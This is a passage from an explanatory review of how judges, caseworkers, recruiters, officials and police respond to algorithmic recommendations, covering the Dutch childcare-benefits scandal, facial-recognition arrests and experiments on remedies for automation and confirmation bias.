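Such a gap can arise even if no judge treats Black and white defendants differently. For example, a rural judge might follow 60% of lenient recommendations and an urban judge 40%, regardless of race. If the rural judge sees 90 white defendants and 10 Black defendants with lenient recommendations, and the urban judge sees 50 of each, white defendants benefit from the recommendation in 74 of 140 cases (53%) and Black defendants in 26 of 60 (43%).

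Something like this seems to have happened in Kentucky. When Albright allowed each judge to respond differently to the reform, the racial difference shrank by three quarters and was no longer significant. Judges whose share of Black defendants was ten percentage points higher responded about four points less to the recommendation. This relationship was also no longer significant when Albright accounted for whether a county was rural.

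The Kentucky records show racial differences in overriding across the state as a whole, which matter to Black defendants because the same recommendation may benefit them less. The records are consistent with individual judges following advice selectively by race, as lay people did in Green and Chen's experiment, but don't establish that judges did this. The 2025 version of Albright's paper leaves the racial result out of its abstract, introduction and conclusion.

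### Virginia: when judges have other aims

Judges in Virginia use risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores changed sentences but did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. In the 2019 version, they reported that defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores received shorter ones. But judges also systematically departed from the advice, for instance by being lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending.

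This leniency can be a considered choice, because many judges think young people are less to blame for what they do, and a sentencing judge may properly take blame into account. A researcher who measured only reoffending would count it as an error. The law gave the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city a single aim, so they were not free to weigh blame, and an override that looks like poor prediction can be a mistake in their court.

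Yi-Jen Ho of Tulane University viewed the advice more favourably in another study of sentencing in Virginia. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, following the AI's recommendations reduced incarceration and reoffending, and the recommendations narrowed the gap between men's and women's sentences. But when the AI recommended probation for low-risk offenders, judges more often refused alternatives to incarceration if the offender was Black.

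Ho's finding is more direct evidence of unequal overriding than the low release rate in Kentucky, because Ho compared similar offenders who received the same recommendation. But they were similar only in the facts Ho could observe. A judge may have seen a victim's statement or a history of missed appointments that the data left out. The Kentucky results also show why it matters whether the same judges sentenced both groups.

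The benefits Ho reports are not typical of the research. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed studies of AI tools in pretrial and sentencing decisions and concluded that the tools have at most a modest effect on judges' decisions.

### Child welfare: overrides that helped

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. A tool gives them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the family's administrative records. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a period when the tool miscalculated some of its inputs because of a technical fault, so screeners saw some scores that were too high and others that were too low.

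The researchers compared the scores shown to screeners with the scores the tool should have produced. Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This design largely avoids the problem of missing outcomes, because the researchers could identify a faulty score without knowing what later happened to the child.

The screeners may never have realised that the tool was broken. They had the caller's account and could look up the family's history, so their own assessment would often have been closer to the correct score than to the faulty one. A screener who trusted that assessment would have overridden many of the faulty scores. Even a correct score is only a prediction, so the study does not show that the overrides made children safer.

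Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, examined four years of decisions in the same county. They estimated that if the county had relied on the tool alone, the share of reports chosen for investigation would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With the workers' decisions, the gap was 9 points. In interviews, workers described weighing the whole situation and making allowances for information the tool did not have.

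The county called the comparison hypothetical, since it had never intended the tool to decide alone. It later sent the researchers an updated dataset and different instructions for preparing it. The main result held when they repeated the analysis.

A narrower gap doesn't mean that workers chose well. Suppose a tool recommended investigating 70% of reports about Black children and 50% of those about white children. If workers replaced half of its recommendations with coin tosses, the rates would be 60% and 50%, and the gap would halve. To know whether the actual overrides were better than coin tosses, researchers would need to know which children were in danger. Cheng and colleagues' results on accuracy were less clear than those on disparity.

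*The Impact of Algorithmic Tools on Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2022) describes a trial in Colorado that randomised whether child-protection workers could see a child's risk score. The researchers used hospital records to measure outcomes for children whether or not the agency had investigated their families. Giving workers the score reduced hospital admissions for injuries and narrowed racial disparities in contact with the agency.

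The workers did not achieve this simply by investigating the children with the highest scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that having the score left them freer to consider other details of the report. The trial is good evidence that people and an algorithm together can do better than people alone. The explanation is less certain, because the trial randomly assigned who saw the score but not how they used it. The size of the benefit is also uncertain, because serious injuries are rare. The agency never let the algorithm decide alone, so the trial does not show whether overriding it improved the results.

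### Recruitment at Jobindex

Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who overrode hiring recommendations more often ended up with worse hires. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) instead examine gender balance, using records from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works.

For each vacancy, a Jobindex recruiter searches more than 180,000 CVs for suitable people to contact. Since 2023, an AI has first offered a list of 100 candidates, which the recruiter can use or ignore. Between April 2023 and July 2025, recruiters checked the list for 37,070 jobs and skipped it for 21,695.

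The researchers took the share of available women whom recruiters or the AI selected and divided it by the corresponding share of men. A ratio of 1 means parity, and a ratio of 0.8 means that a woman in the database was four fifths as likely to be selected as a man. To represent the AI acting alone, they took its top candidates for each job, up to the number the recruiter contacted.

| Method of selection | Women's selection rate relative to men's |
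|---|---|
| AI's top candidates, all jobs | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who checked the list, all contacts | 0.85 |
| Contacts chosen from the list | 0.79 |
| Contacts found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together produced the fairest selections. They report a difference of 0.063 from recruiters working alone, but their averages of 0.854 and 0.813 differ by only 0.041.

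Even that gap may have little to do with the AI, because recruiters chose when to check the list, partly according to the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill. The AI's own top candidates had a ratio of 0.71 for the jobs where recruiters checked the list and, judging from its overall ratio of 0.70, roughly 0.68 for the jobs where they didn't. The two sets of jobs therefore differed by about 0.03 before any recruiter had selected anyone, which could account for much of the gap.

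The comparison within the same jobs is more convincing. Where recruiters checked the list, the ratio was 0.71 among the AI's top candidates and 0.79 among the people the recruiters contacted from it, so their choices corrected part of the imbalance.

They did so without seeing candidates' names, photographs or gender, which Jobindex hides. The professionals in the European hiring experiment, by contrast, saw each applicant's gender and nationality. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been aiming for diversity, consciously or not, but that would have been difficult unless they could guess gender from the rest of the CV. Recruiters may instead have valued different qualifications. The researchers also suspect that the AI learned biases from a period when recruiters could see names and photographs.

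The main figures compare everyone in the database, whether or not they were qualified for the job, so a ratio below 1 does not prove discrimination. Among people whose CVs fell into the relevant category, recruiters contacted women 0.59 times as often as men for electricians' jobs, but 1.39 times as often for executive and board positions. Women were overrepresented in 13 of the 87 categories.

The records can't show whether overriding the AI produced better candidates, because Jobindex does not find out whom its clients hire and 71% of the people its recruiters contacted never responded. Jobs with a more even gender balance had very slightly higher rates of positive replies, so there is no sign that balance reduced candidates' interest.

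### Behaviour and belief

None of these studies had a record of what reviewers thought of each case before they saw the algorithm's output, so researchers can't test for confirmation bias as they did in the diagnostic experiments. Even a record of the reviewer's estimate would not fully explain the decision, which also depends on how much risk the reviewer will accept. Suppose one judge puts a defendant's chance of misconduct at 30% and detains anyone above 25%, while another puts it at 20% and detains anyone above 15%. Both override a recommendation to release, the first because they estimate a higher risk and the second because they tolerate less of it. If a judge overrides these recommendations more often for Black defendants, the records may show the inequality, but not whether the judge overestimates their risk or applies a stricter standard to them.

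Judges' standards can change with their circumstances. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. The judges' beliefs about defendants are unlikely to have shifted with the election, so fear of criticism is a more plausible explanation.

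Courts and agencies could learn more by having reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the score. This would show whether reviewers resisted the score more for some groups than for others. Asking for a reason with each override would help less, because a reviewer who is protecting a first impression can usually find an acceptable reason for the override.

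## Case reports: Dutch childcare benefits and arrests after facial recognition

Court and agency records show what many reviewers did, but seldom why they did it. A case report covers one affair in much more detail, using emails, internal memos, interviews and lawsuits. With enough of this material, an investigator can trace how an algorithm's output made someone suspicious, what that person looked for next, and how they treated the evidence they found.

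Case reports can't measure how often this happens. When a detective notices that a facial-recognition match is wrong and moves on, the news doesn't report it, so the known cases would look much the same whether detectives caught half of the wrong matches or nearly all of them. Case reports also don't show what would have happened without the algorithm. Police arrested innocent people long before they had facial recognition, and Dutch officials were ordering parents to repay childcare benefits years before they had a risk model.

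### The Dutch risk model

The Netherlands helps about 583,000 households pay for childcare. The tax authority's benefits office pays parents in advance, often before it has checked their claims, so families can owe money they have already spent. According to DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021), thousands of parents lost their benefits between 2004 and 2019 and had to repay everything they had received, sometimes because of small mistakes. By November 2021, about 15,000 people had received €30,000 each in compensation and thousands more were waiting.

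*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes how the office chose which applications to check. From 2013, it used a model trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model combined several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the nursery, into a risk score from 0 to 1. Each month, staff checked the 100 highest-scoring applications by hand. The check could delay a parent's payment, and the office usually asked for supporting documents.

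One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Not having it raised the score, though the office's director said this alone was never enough to produce a high score. Associated Press (2020) reported that the office had targeted people for holding double nationality, but the model counted anyone with Dutch nationality as Dutch, even if they also held another. The regulator's documents confirm that the model used the indicator from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax authority said the model had used it since 2013. The office dropped the indicator when retraining showed that it no longer helped predict errors.

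Nationality was a crude guide to who qualified. EU citizens registered with a Dutch municipality and people from outside the EU with a valid residence permit could also qualify, but both groups received higher scores than Dutch citizens. The regulator concluded that the office could have used a more precise indicator, and that using nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

The staff who checked the selected applications could see each applicant's nationality, but not which indicators had raised the score. They therefore couldn't tell when nationality had contributed and discount it, and a prejudiced reviewer could supply their own reason for the selection. The regulator concluded that the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions did not apply, because a person assessed each selected application.

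### The officials' own searches

Apart from using the model, officials also used nationality to look for fraud. In July 2013, the office requested monthly lists of applicants' nationalities to spot sudden increases. In one email, an official planned to compare applications by "ethnicity" with an earlier list to see whether anything looked odd. The tax authority later said the official had meant nationality.

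In two cases in 2014, a tip about particular people or accounts led officials to look up everyone of the same nationality.

| | "Arena", January 2014 | "Beilen", February 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| The tip | 120 to 150 tax returns, nearly all with false deductions for gifts, came from an internet address linked to a Ghanaian organisation in Amsterdam | Two citizen numbers from an earlier fraud case had become active again |
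| The search | All Ghanaian nationals who had claimed a benefit since the start of 2013, including 6,047 who had claimed childcare benefit | All 363 Bulgarian nationals who had applied for childcare benefit between 1 June 2013 and 1 January 2014 |
| The result | Officials found no clear link between nationality and misuse, and the tax authority says they took the matter no further | Officials classed 246 people as risky and decided to write to them |

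The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could not find out why the Arena tip led to a search of all Ghanaian claimants. The employee who described it said the suspicion had been that someone was exploiting Ghanaians, not that Ghanaians were committing fraud.

The Arena officials recorded evidence against their suspicion. They wrote in their memo that location was a more likely explanation than nationality, given where most of the applicants lived. Yet the office kept requesting nationalities in fraud investigations for another five years, until June 2019.

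The tax authority said that, in its experience, organised fraud could involve people from the same background, such as relatives, neighbours or people of the same nationality. The regulator found nothing in the searches or memos to support this claim about nationality. The memos could hardly have tested it, because they covered groups already under suspicion. They could show how often suspected groups shared a nationality, which is the numerator of the likelihood ratio, but not how often honest groups did. Parents who use the same childminding agency often live near each other and may share a nationality for innocent reasons.

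Officials occasionally looked up the model's risk scores for people named in a tip, to see whether many were high. Those scores already partly reflected nationality, so an official who treated a shared foreign nationality and a set of high scores as two separate warning signs would have counted nationality twice. The regulator documented the look-ups, but it is not known whether any official reasoned this way.

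The model could also have learned from the officials' suspicions. If its examples of incorrect applications came from claims that staff had rejected, and staff examined foreigners' claims more harshly, retraining would have strengthened the link between nationality and risk. But retraining eventually removed the nationality indicator, which suggests that any such feedback loop was too weak to sustain itself.

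### Explaining the Dutch case

The nationality searches are the best evidence of confirmation bias in the affair, because officials kept looking for a pattern that their own work had failed to find. Their intentions are less clear. The regulator could not establish that the office intended to distinguish people by race or ethnicity, and a later parliamentary committee stated in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024) that it had not investigated officials' intentions. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* nonetheless describes the result as racial profiling. NL Times reported that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely to be selected for checks.

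There is less evidence about how staff treated the applications that the model selected. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who surveyed Dutch civil servants soon after the scandal, consider the scandal an example of selective adherence. To confirm this, researchers would need to compare how often staff rejected selected applications from Dutch and non-Dutch parents with otherwise similar files. To find automation bias, they would need to know how often staff rejected valid applications that they would have approved without the model. The regulator's findings concern whom the office checked and what data it used, so they don't show whether either bias occurred.

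Rules imposed from above explain much of the harm, even if no reviewer was biased. The parliamentary committee found that the office had reclaimed the whole benefit over a wrong date of birth, a missing signature or a small error in the hours of care. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 families, and 30% of the files in each contain a small error. If the office checks 100 files in the first group and 50 in the second, and reclaims the whole benefit whenever it finds an error, 30 families in the first group and 15 in the second will owe everything, even though reviewers treat every file the same way.

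The courts did not stop this. In DutchNews.nl, Bert Marseille, a professor of public administration, criticised the country's highest administrative court for failing to see the problem with demanding thousands of euros over a tiny error.

The model also can't account for most of the damage. At 100 applications a month, staff would have checked about 8,400 between 2013 and 2019, and presumably cleared some of them. They may have checked more, since the office also said that it checked nearly every application scoring above 0.8. But by late 2021, the state had already compensated some 15,000 people, and the harm had begun nine years before the model was introduced. A hundred files a month also doesn't seem an overwhelming workload for a national agency. The model mattered mainly because it made some families more likely to face an unforgiving rule.

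### Arrests after a facial-recognition match

When American police have a picture of an unknown suspect, they can use facial-recognition software to search a database for similar faces. The ACLU, a civil-liberties group, points out that most or all of the people the software finds will not be the person in the picture. If the offender isn't in the database, everyone it finds is innocent. Many police departments therefore tell officers to treat a match as a lead and to find other evidence before making an arrest.

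The Washington Post reported in January 2025, in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that officers had often skipped this step. Police called an uncorroborated result a "100% match" in one report, and wrote in another that police had used the software to "immediately and unquestionably" identify a suspected thief. The Post counted at least eight wrongful arrests, and the ACLU has since counted more than a dozen.

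The Post identified 75 police departments that used facial recognition software. Nearly two thirds of the 23 departments with sufficiently detailed records had made arrests without corroborating evidence, according to *AI Facial Recognition Software Is Fueling A Rise In False Arrests*, a summary of the investigation. This figure is a share of departments, not of arrests.

Christopher Gatlin, a father of four in Missouri, became a suspect after a transit police detective ran a poor-quality image through facial recognition software. Slashdot's *Arrested by AI*, which quotes the Post, notes that Gatlin had no apparent ties to the crime scene and no history of violent offences. He could not pay a $75,000 bond and spent more than 16 months in jail. The case against him ended in March 2024, according to another AI Incident Database entry.

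The officer in the Gatlin case proceeded without supporting evidence, but in Nijeer Parks's case there was strong evidence against the match. DNA and fingerprints pointed to another potential suspect, according to documents from a lawsuit Parks later filed. Techdirt's *Cops Are Still Bypassing Facial Recognition Controls To Build Cases* quotes the Post's finding that there was no indication anyone had ever charged that man.

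Contrary evidence can also be ambiguous. In November 2022, police in Georgia arrested Randal Reid over the theft of $10,000 worth of purses in Louisiana. Police had used facial recognition and blurry shop footage to obtain the warrants. According to Nautilus' *Human Super-Recognizers See Faces Better Than AI* (2023), the algorithm had missed a mole on Reid's face, and police took a week to realise their mistake. An officer who compared the pictures could have noticed the mole, but one who already believed the match could have assumed the footage was too blurry to show it. Rabin and Schrag's model describes this kind of misreading, which is much harder to make when fingerprints fit someone else.

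In several cases, officers relied only on their own view that the faces matched, or showed a photo of the suspect to witnesses. A witness's identification is less independent than it seems, because the software has already selected someone who looks like the offender. Suppose a witness would pick out the real offender 60% of the time and an ordinary innocent person 10% of the time. An identification would then raise the probability that the suspect is the offender from 50% to 86%. If the suspect is a lookalike whom the witness would pick 40% of the time even if innocent, the probability should rise only to 60%.

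### Experiments on matching faces and fingerprints

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested whether a suggested answer changes how people compare faces. They recruited 376 paid volunteers, none selected as trained examiners, and analysed the answers of 343. Each volunteer judged 12 difficult pairs of photographs. Some saw only the faces. Others also saw each pair labelled as the same person or different people, supposedly by a computer or another person. Each pair was labelled "same" for half of these volunteers and "different" for the other half, so the labels contained no useful information.

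| Label | Said "same person" when the faces matched | Said "same person" when they did not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

The labels changed how much similarity volunteers required before calling two faces a match, but barely changed how well volunteers could tell faces apart. Labels from a computer and from a person had nearly the same effect, although more volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify faces (18%) than a computer's (8%).

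This change may have been rational. Volunteers who assumed the labels were usually right should have required less similarity after reading "same person". By the benchmark for a yes-or-no case, a volunteer who was right 75% of the time and thought the computer was more accurate should have followed its label in most disagreements. The volunteers gave the labels much less weight than that. Howard and colleagues report a shift of a full step on their seven-point scale, but this applies only to the middle of the scale. The average shift was 0.39 points.

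The most important result for policing may be that volunteers accepted 19% of pairs of different people as a match even without a label. The "same" label added another six percentage points. The researchers had chosen difficult pairs, partly by using an algorithm to find similar faces, much as a database search does. On this evidence, an officer asked to confirm a match by eye would often approve a lookalike even if the software did not influence their judgement.

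*COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that labels had a larger effect when masks made the faces harder to compare. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that people in a hurry relied more on the algorithm. It also describes an earlier experiment in which participants followed labels even though the researchers had told them to ignore the labels.

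Computer searches give fingerprint examiners a ranked list of possible matches. In a 2012 experiment, Itiel Dror and colleagues changed where the true match appeared in lists that working examiners received as part of their normal casework. Examiners were more likely to make false identifications near the top of the list, even when the true match was further down.

Reviewers also differ in their ability to recognise faces. Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of face recognition ability and race*, compared people's judgements of facial similarity with those of six algorithms. Nearly 4,000 participants took a standard face-recognition test, and those who scored highest agreed most with the algorithms, according to CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026). For some algorithms, agreement also depended on whether the faces were Black or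 white.

The university presents this as evidence about human review, and Dobolyi argues that organisations should measure how good their reviewers are. But the study appears to have measured whether people and algorithms saw the same similarities, not whether people accepted a match an algorithm showed them. Good recognisers may agree with good algorithms because both are usually right. They would probably approve fewer lookalikes than average reviewers, but could still miss errors they share with the software. Howard and colleagues warn that people and algorithms may find the same facial features misleading.

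### Explaining the arrests

The phrase "100% match" suggests automation bias, since the officer treated a similarity search as proof. Ignoring the DNA and fingerprints in the Parks case looks more like confirmation bias. Both can occur in the same case, when an officer first accepts the software's answer and then defends it as their own. But the case reports don't include what the officers thought before they saw the match, and some officers may simply not have read the contrary evidence.

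Workload could explain why officers failed to check an alibi, and the experiment on time pressure makes this more plausible. Workload is a weaker explanation when contrary evidence was already in the file. Instructions from above explain less in the American cases than in the Netherlands, where the rules made the harm worse. In most of the American cases, officers broke their own department's rules by failing to corroborate the match, though supervisors may have tolerated this or pressed for quick arrests.

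Prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges could catch these errors later, but often they don't know that police used the software. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) drew on records of more than 1,000 investigations in 15 states and found that many defendants never learned it had been used. Mitha Nandagopalan, a lawyer for the Innocence Project, told The Daily Record (2026) that officers who seek a warrant without mentioning facial recognition are "hiding or burying the unreliable step". A judge who reads that an officer and a witness both recognised the suspect may treat these as independent identifications, even though both began with the same search.

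## Trials of changed review procedures

When an officer and a witness both start from the same facial-recognition match, neither can independently check the other. Any reviewer who sees an algorithm's answer before studying the case has a similar problem. Organisations can try to fix this by changing the order of the steps, the information that comes with the answer, or what reviewers expect to happen afterwards, or by bringing in a second person. Researchers have tested versions of all these remedies, and several reduce one bias but risk increasing another.

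### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Judgement-first review keeps the algorithm from influencing the reviewer's first answer, so agreement between the two is stronger evidence that the answer is correct. But the reviewer may then defend that first answer because they have already committed to it.

Which effect matters more depends on how accurate the algorithm is. Suppose reviewers are right 80% of the time on their own, and their errors are independent of the algorithm's. If they see its answer first, they accept it in 80% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. If they answer first, they accept it in only 40% of those cases. These invented rates would give the following numbers of correct final decisions per 100 cases.

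| Algorithm's accuracy | Reviewer sees its answer first | Reviewer answers first |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88 | 84 |
| 60% | 64 | 72 |
| 0% | 16 | 48 |

When reviewers judge a case before seeing the algorithm's output, they make four fewer correct decisions if the algorithm is very good and eight more if it is mediocre. Researchers often test reviewers with an AI they have designed to make many mistakes, which makes this procedure look better than it would with a good system.

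In the experiments by Agudo and colleagues, people judged defendants more accurately before seeing a wrong AI assessment than after seeing one. This shows that a wrong assessment can mislead people. But because the more accurate judgements were made without the AI, it doesn't show that judging first improves the final decisions people make after seeing the AI's assessment. The experiments also don't establish that judging first makes people less accurate when the AI is right. In those cases, people who saw the assessment before judging seemed more accurate in the first experiment, but the second, which had a larger sample, found no significant difference.

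Judgement-first review is one kind of "cognitive forcing", a procedure that interrupts quick decisions to make people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists, pauses before a diagnosis, and rules that make a doctor name an alternative before accepting the first diagnosis. It also describes earlier research in which people relied less on bad suggestions if they had to consider why the AI might be wrong. People often found the most effective procedures frustrating or cumbersome. In a busy office, they might start typing any answer just to see the AI's.

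Forcing procedures reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make single decisions, according to the research that *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews. But in one experiment it cites, with 373 participants, three such procedures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. They failed particularly among people with a low "need for cognition", who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

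### Heart sounds and a failing AI

Judging first also failed to help in a trial published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026 and described in *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026). Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI whose accuracy the researchers lowered from 90% to 60%, then 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of them volunteered that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly.

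One group formed their own view of each recording before seeing the AI's answer. This did not improve their performance. In the final block, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

The result is surprising because judging first should help most when the AI is always wrong. Physicians would lose nothing by keeping every first answer, so stubbornness can't explain the lower score. False confirmation might explain part of it. If each recording had only two possible classifications, an AI that was always wrong would have matched every wrong first answer. The researchers also deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues in the final block, which may have led physicians to misclassify recordings regardless of the AI. Separating these causes would require knowing how well physicians classify the same recordings without the AI.

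The 13-point gap could also be due to chance. The overall score of 58% suggests that the two groups were about equal in size, with roughly 24 physicians each. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the gap would have a margin of error of about 14 points. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against a large benefit from judging first than for any harm.

More than a third of the physicians were still in training. Neely points out that most real systems fail less abruptly, but a gradual decline would probably be even harder to notice.

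### Explanations

Explanations are supposed to help reviewers catch errors by showing what an output depends on. Two common methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each fact about a case contributed to the prediction. For example, they might estimate that a balcony added $500 to the predicted price of a flat. That figure is the balcony's effect on the prediction, which may differ from what the balcony is actually worth.

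Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (*Expl(AI)ned*, 2023) studied what people learn from explanations of an AI's predictions. In their first study, 607 lay people decided whether to invest with borrowers, knowing only ten traits of each, such as patience and competitiveness. They made ten decisions alone and 20 with the AI's predictions, then judged the first ten borrowers again without the AI. Some participants also saw how each trait had contributed to the predictions.

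When participants saw the explanations, they moved towards the AI's reasoning even where it contradicted their own. They had initially given the most weight to a borrower's agreeableness, which barely affected the AI's predictions, and the explanations reduced that weight by 45%. The explanations also reduced the weight participants gave to the prediction itself by 27%, so explanations can make people less deferential to the AI.

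After they lost access to the AI, participants who had seen only its predictions weighed borrowers' traits much as they had before, while those who had seen explanations judged borrowers differently. In a second study, 153 property professionals estimated listing prices for real German flats. Bauer and colleagues conclude that the lasting changes in judgement are subject to confirmation bias, so misconceptions can persist and even accumulate.

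An estate agent who overvalues balconies might take every explanation that gives a balcony a high value as proof, and dismiss the others as quirks of the model. After 50 flats, the agent would be surer than before, even if the explanations were evenly split. Rabin and Schrag modelled this kind of misreading. However, an agent with years of sales experience may have good reason to doubt an explanation that contradicts it, so one-sided learning is an error only if the agent trusts the old belief more than the evidence for it justifies.

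*(Tho)roughly Explained*, a project summary from the German financial research institute SAFE, warns against adding explanations to AI systems indiscriminately. If users learn mainly what confirms their beliefs from the explanations and then apply it elsewhere, they could, in an extreme case, discriminate more.

Explanations may also speed up agreement. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, timed 23 healthcare professionals as they decided whether to admit fictional cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital. A tool recommended admission or discharge and gave a severity score. The professionals saw only this output for the first five patients, then also saw charts explaining it for the other five.

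| Median decision time | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Decision agreed with the tool | 48 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Decision went against the tool | 61 seconds | 84 seconds |

Professionals agreed with the tool faster when it explained its recommendation, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04). They were also slower to disagree, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.17). Wysocki and colleagues see a risk of confirmation bias, because a clinician who finds familiar reasons in an explanation may stop looking for others. But they did not record what the professionals thought before seeing the recommendation, so some who agreed may have been undecided until the tool persuaded them, which would be closer to automation bias. Practice could also have made people faster, because the explained cases always came second.

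Each set of five patients included one whom the tool wrongly recommended sending home, because it assessed only COVID-19 and did not account for cancer emergencies. Fifteen of the 23 professionals followed the wrong recommendation that came without an explanation, and 11 of 23 followed the one that came with an explanation. The explanation may have helped, but the two patients had different conditions, and a difference of four people could easily be due to chance.

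Reviewers probably benefit most from explanations they can check quickly. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. For example, a benefits officer can quickly check a note that the date of birth on page 3 doesn't match the passport. A chart showing that income contributed 0.2 to a risk score is much harder to check, because the officer would need to know how much income should have contributed.

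*The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, recommends "explainability dashboards" to reduce cognitive biases such as automation bias. It also calls for oversight to reduce confirmation bias, but results from Bauer and colleagues suggest that a dashboard could worsen it. In the Dutch police experiment, explanations had no significant effect on officers' trust in either kind of advice.

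### Holding reviewers to account

People who expect to justify a decision may look for weaknesses in their reasoning first. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that this kind of accountability could reduce automation bias. It might also make reviewers more careful about accepting a low score because it fits a stereotype.

*Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, by Busuioc and Alon-Barkat, describes an experiment that repeated their study of Dutch teachers, but with participants randomly chosen to expect that they would have to account for their decisions. Busuioc and Alon-Barkat don't appear to have published the results.

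Even a well-run experiment could easily miss the effect of accountability. In the researchers' earlier study of the general public, participants followed the low score only 3.7 percentage points more often for the teacher with a Moroccan surname. If accountability eliminated that gap, an experiment would need roughly 8,000 participants, about nine times as many as the earlier study had, for an 80% chance of detecting the change. There may also be no gap to remove, since the difference was in the opposite direction among the civil servants in the third study.

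Paying reviewers for good decisions is a related approach. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) attributes over-reliance on AI partly to how organisations reward the people who work with it, and reports that better incentives significantly reduced over-reliance and improved performance. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, however, a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no significant effect. Such a bonus may not motivate people to check carefully if they doubt they will finish near the top.

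Requiring reviewers to justify their decisions can also increase bias. If reviewers must give reasons only when they override the algorithm, they can avoid explaining themselves by accepting its answer. If they have already recorded a first answer, they may prepare for questions by collecting arguments for it. Managers could reduce the first risk by also asking for reasons for a random sample of acceptances, and the second by telling reviewers about these checks before they form a view.

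### Reminders that AI makes mistakes

Vicente and Matute tested a simpler remedy in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. They used the tissue-sample task from their earlier research, with a simulated AI that was always wrong about one type of sample. In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. The other two experiments, with 198 and 243 online volunteers, used a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the samples that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

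| | Warned, with AI | Not warned, with AI | Warned, after AI removed | Not warned, after AI removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 13% | 29% | 7% | 19% |
| Experiment 2 | 17% | 30% | 14% | 28% |
| Experiment 3 | 32% | 35% | 15% | 24% |

The warning clearly reduced errors in the second experiment, but in the third, the same message made almost no difference while the AI was on. Participants in the third experiment who worked without the AI misclassified 4% of these samples in the same phase, while warned participants who had the AI made errors at about eight times that rate. Across the two experiments combined, error rates were about 24% with the warning and 32% without it.

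In the third experiment, unwarned participants made significantly more errors after the AI was gone than the group that had never used it, while warned participants did not. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the bias people carried over from the AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so this experiment alone is weak support for their conclusion.

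The paper also recommends emphasising how often an AI is wrong rather than how often it is right. In the first experiment, a third group read that 80% of the recommendations were correct, while another group read that 20% were wrong. With the AI on, the third group misclassified 20% of the critical samples, compared with 13% for the other group. The difference was far from statistically significant, so the wording may not matter.

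The warnings did not noticeably increase mistakes on samples where the AI was right. However, participants could do this task almost perfectly without help, so they lost little by ignoring the AI. A dermatologist who is often wrong about difficult lesions could make more mistakes by ignoring it. A reminder that AI makes mistakes also gives a confident reviewer a reason to dismiss an answer they dislike, and none of the warnings included a reminder that participants might be wrong too.

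### Combining independent judgements

These remedies all rely on reviewers to respond sensibly to an AI's advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, evaluated a procedure that doesn't, the hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case independently, and whichever answer this person supports is final.

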